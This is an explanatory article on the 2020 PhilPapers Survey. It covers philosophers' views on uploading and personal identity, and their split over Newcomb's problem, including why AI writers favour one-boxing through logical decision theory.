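The 13-point gap suggests that some philosophers would accept survival in a new body but not in a computer. Among respondents randomly assigned the uploading question, the share who answered "survival" was even lower, at about 32%, so the gap is not due to people who volunteered to answer that question.

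Still, the gap does not measure how many philosophers doubt that an upload would be conscious. Some may think an upload would be conscious but a person can't survive without a biological brain. Others may think a person survives uploading but not teletransportation, for example because they imagined a gradual upload but a sudden teletransporter. The last column also leaves out respondents who took neither side, and the two questions had different respondents.

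Among philosophers in comparable departments, the share who considered teletransportation survival was nearly the same in 2009 and 2020 (36.2% and 36.0%), while the share who considered it death rose from 31.1% to 34.3%. Survival was still the slightly more common view in this group in 2020, although death was more common in the headline figures.

The survey also asked what makes someone the same person over time. The psychological view, that it is continuity of memory and other mental states, had 43.7% support. The biological view, that the same organism or brain must survive, had 19.1%. Another 14.9% chose the further-fact view, that identity involves something beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as a soul. In comparable departments, support for the psychological view rose from 33.6% in 2009 to 37.0% in 2020.

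More philosophers endorsed the psychological view than thought people would survive the teletransporter. A philosopher can accept the psychological view and still deny that people would survive because, as Chalmers notes, psychological theories require the right sort of continuity. She might hold, for instance, that memories preserve a person only if the same brain carries them forward. She would then reject the third premise of the case for uploading, which allows a computer to carry them.

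### How the answers go together

The belief that a person survives uploading has a correlation of 0.65 with the belief that a person survives the teletransporter. It has a correlation of 0.36 with both the psychological view of personal identity and the attribution of consciousness to AI. For AI, Bourget and Chalmers gave each respondent a single score based on the most advanced AI systems that the respondent considered conscious.

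The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of answers that a straight-line relationship with the other set accounts for. That share is about 42% for the teletransporter and 13% for each of the other two. The teletransporter correlation, 0.65, is among the largest in the survey. The largest, 0.72, is between theism and the view that design explains why the universe is suited to life. A correlation of 0.36 is high for this survey, but low enough that many people could expect conscious AI and still think that uploading is death.

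Answers on uploading follow answers on the teletransporter much more closely than answers on AI. This suggests that views about personal identity matter more to the answer "death" than doubts about conscious machines do. The comparison somewhat favors the teletransporter, though, because both survival questions offer the same two answers, and the vagueness of "future AI systems" probably weakens the correlation with AI.

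## Newcomb's problem and the split between specialists and other philosophers

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about rational choice. Bourget and Chalmers asked every respondent about it in both 2009 and 2020, so the two surveys can show whether opinion changed. The gap between specialists and other philosophers on this question was one of the larger ones in the survey.

### The two boxes

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) gives the usual version. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

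Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know all of this except what it predicted. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects you to decide by tossing a coin.

Nozick reported that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide about evenly over which choice it is.

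### The case for one box

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The average payoffs are then:

- **One box:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- **Two boxes:** 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has the higher average payoff even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* on average, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 × *p* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.5005, so one-boxing is worth more on average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

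### The case for two boxes

The rival argument ignores the predictor's accuracy:

1. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and your choice cannot change that.
2. If the box holds the million, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
3. If the box is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing.
4. If one option pays more in every possible situation, and your choice does not affect which situation you are in, you should take that option.

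So you should take both boxes. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. The argument depends on the fourth premise's condition that your choice does not affect the situation. Without it, a student could argue that she will either pass or fail her exam, that she would be happier not having studied in either case, and that she should therefore not study. Her argument fails because studying affects whether she passes.

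### Evidence or causes

The argument for one-boxing rests on evidential decision theory, in which you weigh each outcome by its probability given your choice. One-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so it has the higher expected value. The argument for two-boxing rests on causal decision theory, in which you weigh outcomes by what your choice would bring about. If *q* is your probability that the million is already in the box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The two theories usually agree in everyday decisions, because an act is usually evidence for the things it causes.

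Two-boxers reply that the 99% calculation treats a sign as a cause. In one of Nozick's examples, a man slightly prefers an academic career to professional sport. He may have inherited a fatal disease, and anyone who inherited it also inherited a tendency to choose the academic life. Choosing that life would be bad news about his health, but becoming an athlete would not cure him. It seems absurd for him to give up the career he prefers just to avoid the bad news. Nozick conceded that the man's preference should already be evidence of the disease, so his choice might add none. Some defenders of evidential decision theory use this point to argue that their theory does not recommend sport.

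One-boxers reply to the dominance argument with a taunt that the philosopher David Lewis used as the title of a paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" They find it odd to call two-boxing rational when two-boxers average $11,000 and one-boxers average $990,000. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, answers in a 1999 book that the typical two-boxer never had a chance at the million, because the opaque box was empty before she chose. The most she could get was $1,000, and she got it. The typical one-boxer had the million in his opaque box and would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

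That answer is consistent, but it will not satisfy someone who notices that the two people faced different boxes because the predictor expected them to choose differently. Causal decision theorists judge a choice by what it causes once the boxes are filled, while many one-boxers think a good way of choosing should not reliably leave people poor.

*Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer's review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, suggests that realistic versions of the problem might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Lewis described a prisoner's dilemma in which the other prisoner plays the part of the predictor. Each of two prisoners may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other declines to take the $1,000. If the prisoners think very much alike, each one's choice is good evidence of what the other will do, although neither can influence the other.

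### What philosophers answered

| | One box | Two boxes | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, respondents with an opinion | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.2% |
| 2009 survey | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.3% |
| 2020, comparable departments | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |
| Same people, 2009 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.9% |
| Same people, 2020 | 21.7% | 33.5% | 44.8% |

The top row covers 1,071 philosophers. PhilPapers reports that the other 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with it, a higher number than for any other main question. Two-boxing was the most popular answer, but only 23.4% of all respondents endorsed it, while 18.7% endorsed one-boxing. Among those who took a side, about 56% chose two boxes. When Bourget and Chalmers correct for gender and specialization, that share is 55%.

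The survey question was only "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" It did not mention sums of money or the predictor's accuracy, so respondents had to rely on whichever version they remembered. Some who gave "other" answers may have thought the choice depends on these details. The encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem* describes an analysis in which people who disagree are reading the story as two different games, where one-boxing is best in one and two-boxing in the other.

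### Almost no change since 2009

In comparable departments, one-boxing fell from 21.3% in 2009 to 20.1% in 2020, and two-boxing fell from 31.4% to 31.2%. Two-boxing was 5.05 points above the average of the two answers in 2009 and 5.55 points above it in 2020. The swing toward two-boxing (the change in its strength relative to that average) was half a point, which is too small to mean anything in a sample of 648.

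Answers among philosophers who took both surveys also hardly changed. One-boxing and two-boxing each lost about one and a half percentage points to "other", so there was practically no swing between them.

The 2020 headline figure of 39.0% is not directly comparable with the 31.4% from 2009, because only the 2009 figure counts philosophers who did not know the problem. Including them lowers the 2020 figure to 23.4%, eight points below the 2009 figure. This apparent fall is also misleading, because the 2020 survey reached many more departments where philosophers are unfamiliar with the problem. About 40% of all respondents in 2020 were too unfamiliar with the problem to give an opinion or skipped the question, compared with about 27% in departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009.

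In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers to guess the share of two-boxers among those in the profession who took a side on Newcomb's problem. The average guess was 60.0%, and the true figure was 59.6%. Individual guesses were off by about 16 points on average, but the errors canceled out.

### The gap between decision theorists and others

Decision theorists, who study the principles of rational choice, favor two-boxing much more strongly than other philosophers do. The table leaves out "other" answers because specialists are much less likely to be unfamiliar with the problem.

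| | Decision theorists in the sample | One-boxers among decision theorists | One-boxers among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 31 | 29.6% | 40.9% |
| 2020, all departments | 48 | 22.7% | 46.1% |

The groups of decision theorists were small. In 2009, 19 chose two boxes, 8 chose one and 4 chose neither. The 22.7% in 2020 is about ten people. Chance could easily shift the figure by 12 points in a group of that size, but the 2020 gap is 23 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

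It is much less clear that the gap has grown. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, Rob Bensinger compared decision theorists in the 2009 sample with those in comparable departments in 2020, and tentatively concluded that two-boxing had become even more popular among them. But only 22 decision theorists in the 2020 group gave an opinion, and about five of them were one-boxers, compared with about six at the 2009 rate. Much of the apparent widening also comes from the broader 2020 sample, in which non-specialists were more favorable to one-boxing.

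Bensinger also compared specialists in other fields within comparable departments. Nearly all the groups favored two boxes, though usually by a smaller margin than decision theorists did. The exceptions were ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, where 41% chose one box and 29% chose two, and aesthetics, where the figures were 29% and 21%. Those groups had only 17 and 14 members, so a few people could have reversed either result. He guessed that specialists in such fields have had less contact with analytic philosophy and answer more as the general public would. He admitted that he came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and that it did not fit philosophers of gender, race and sexuality, who strongly favored two boxes.

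### Should other philosophers defer to the specialists?

The obvious reason to defer to decision theorists is that they know the arguments best. If studying those arguments tends to turn one-boxers into two-boxers, their opinion is some evidence that the arguments for two-boxing are better.

But the influence may run the other way, since someone who finds causal reasoning compelling may be more likely to write a dissertation on decision theory. Bourget and Chalmers say that they cannot distinguish between the two explanations with their data.

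Of 217 undergraduates who took the 2009 survey, 40 chose one box and 35 chose two, while the professional philosophers in that survey favored two boxes by 292 to 198. Training could explain the difference, but so could selection, since most undergraduates never become professional philosophers and those who do may have differed from their classmates from the start. Researchers would need to follow the same students for years to separate the two explanations.

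A general rule of deferring to specialists would also have consequences that many two-boxers would reject. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but few other philosophers think they should therefore believe in God. Someone who defers on Newcomb's problem but not on theism needs a reason to think that decision theorists are less likely to have chosen their specialty because of views they already held. One reason may be that people seldom grow up strongly attached to two-boxing, but the survey does not test this.

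A person who trusts the specialists might still take one box if she is unsure which theory is right and weighs how much is at stake under each. With a 99% predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 under evidential decision theory, while two-boxing is better by $1,000 under causal decision theory. She should then take one box if she gives evidential decision theory more than about one chance in 980 of being right. Nozick made a related proposal in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), suggesting that both principles be given weight. Critics of this approach doubt that dollars under one theory can be weighed against dollars under another.

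### Why writers on AI care

A nearly perfect predictor of human choices exists only in science fiction, but anyone who has a computer program can predict what it will do by running a copy on the same input beforehand. Two copies of a program may also have to deal with each other, as in Lewis's prisoner's dilemma, and each copy's choice is then excellent evidence of the other's.

Some AI writers have responded with a third family of views, logical decision theories, which recommend one-boxing. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives their rule: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." Two identical calculators show the same answer to the same sum because both carry out the same calculation, although neither affects the other. Likewise, if a predictor works out where your reasoning will lead, its prediction and your choice both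 depend on the result of the same procedure. If that result is "one box", the predictor will have put the million in.

Logical decision theory differs from evidential decision theory. In Nozick's medical example, whether the man has the gene does not depend on a prediction of his decision. A logical decision theorist can therefore advise him to choose the career he prefers and still favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

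Support for one-boxing is much stronger on LessWrong than in philosophy departments. In a 2012 survey of the site's users, 726 chose one box and 78 chose two. This agreement does not make the users a better guide than decision theorists. Most of the site's posts about the problem had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, so users may have picked up the view there, just as graduate students may pick up their teachers' views.

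Bensinger sides firmly with the one-boxers and calls academic decision theorists "astonishingly wrong". He uses the survey to test one explanation of the disagreement, that one-boxers identify with their algorithm and two-boxers with their body. If that were right, decision theorists should tend to think that a person is a particular body. Instead, 67% of the 18 who answered the personal identity question favored the psychological view, and only one of the 12 who answered the uploading question said that the person would die. Bensinger concludes that either the explanation is wrong or decision theorists have not worked out what their view of identity implies. The samples are too small to rule out the explanation, but the results don't support it.

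A two-boxer who commented on the post objected that Bensinger should have asked whether the experts might be right, especially since he agreed with them on so much else. Bensinger replied that he already knew the arguments that persuade them, so giving weight to their authority would count the same evidence twice. This reply is fair for someone who fully understands the arguments. However, the decision theorists also know the main arguments for one-boxing and remain unconvinced, so both sides should be less sure that they have weighed the arguments correctly.

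A causal decision theorist can also accept much of what AI writers say about programs. Before any prediction is made, an engineer who expects her program to face such predictors has a good causal reason to design it to take one box, because that design will cause the predictor to fill the box. She can still hold that once the prediction is made, the program would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. On this view, it can be rational to build a program that makes an irrational choice. Logical decision theorists disagree, arguing that if one-boxing is the right policy to build into a program, it is also the right choice for the program.
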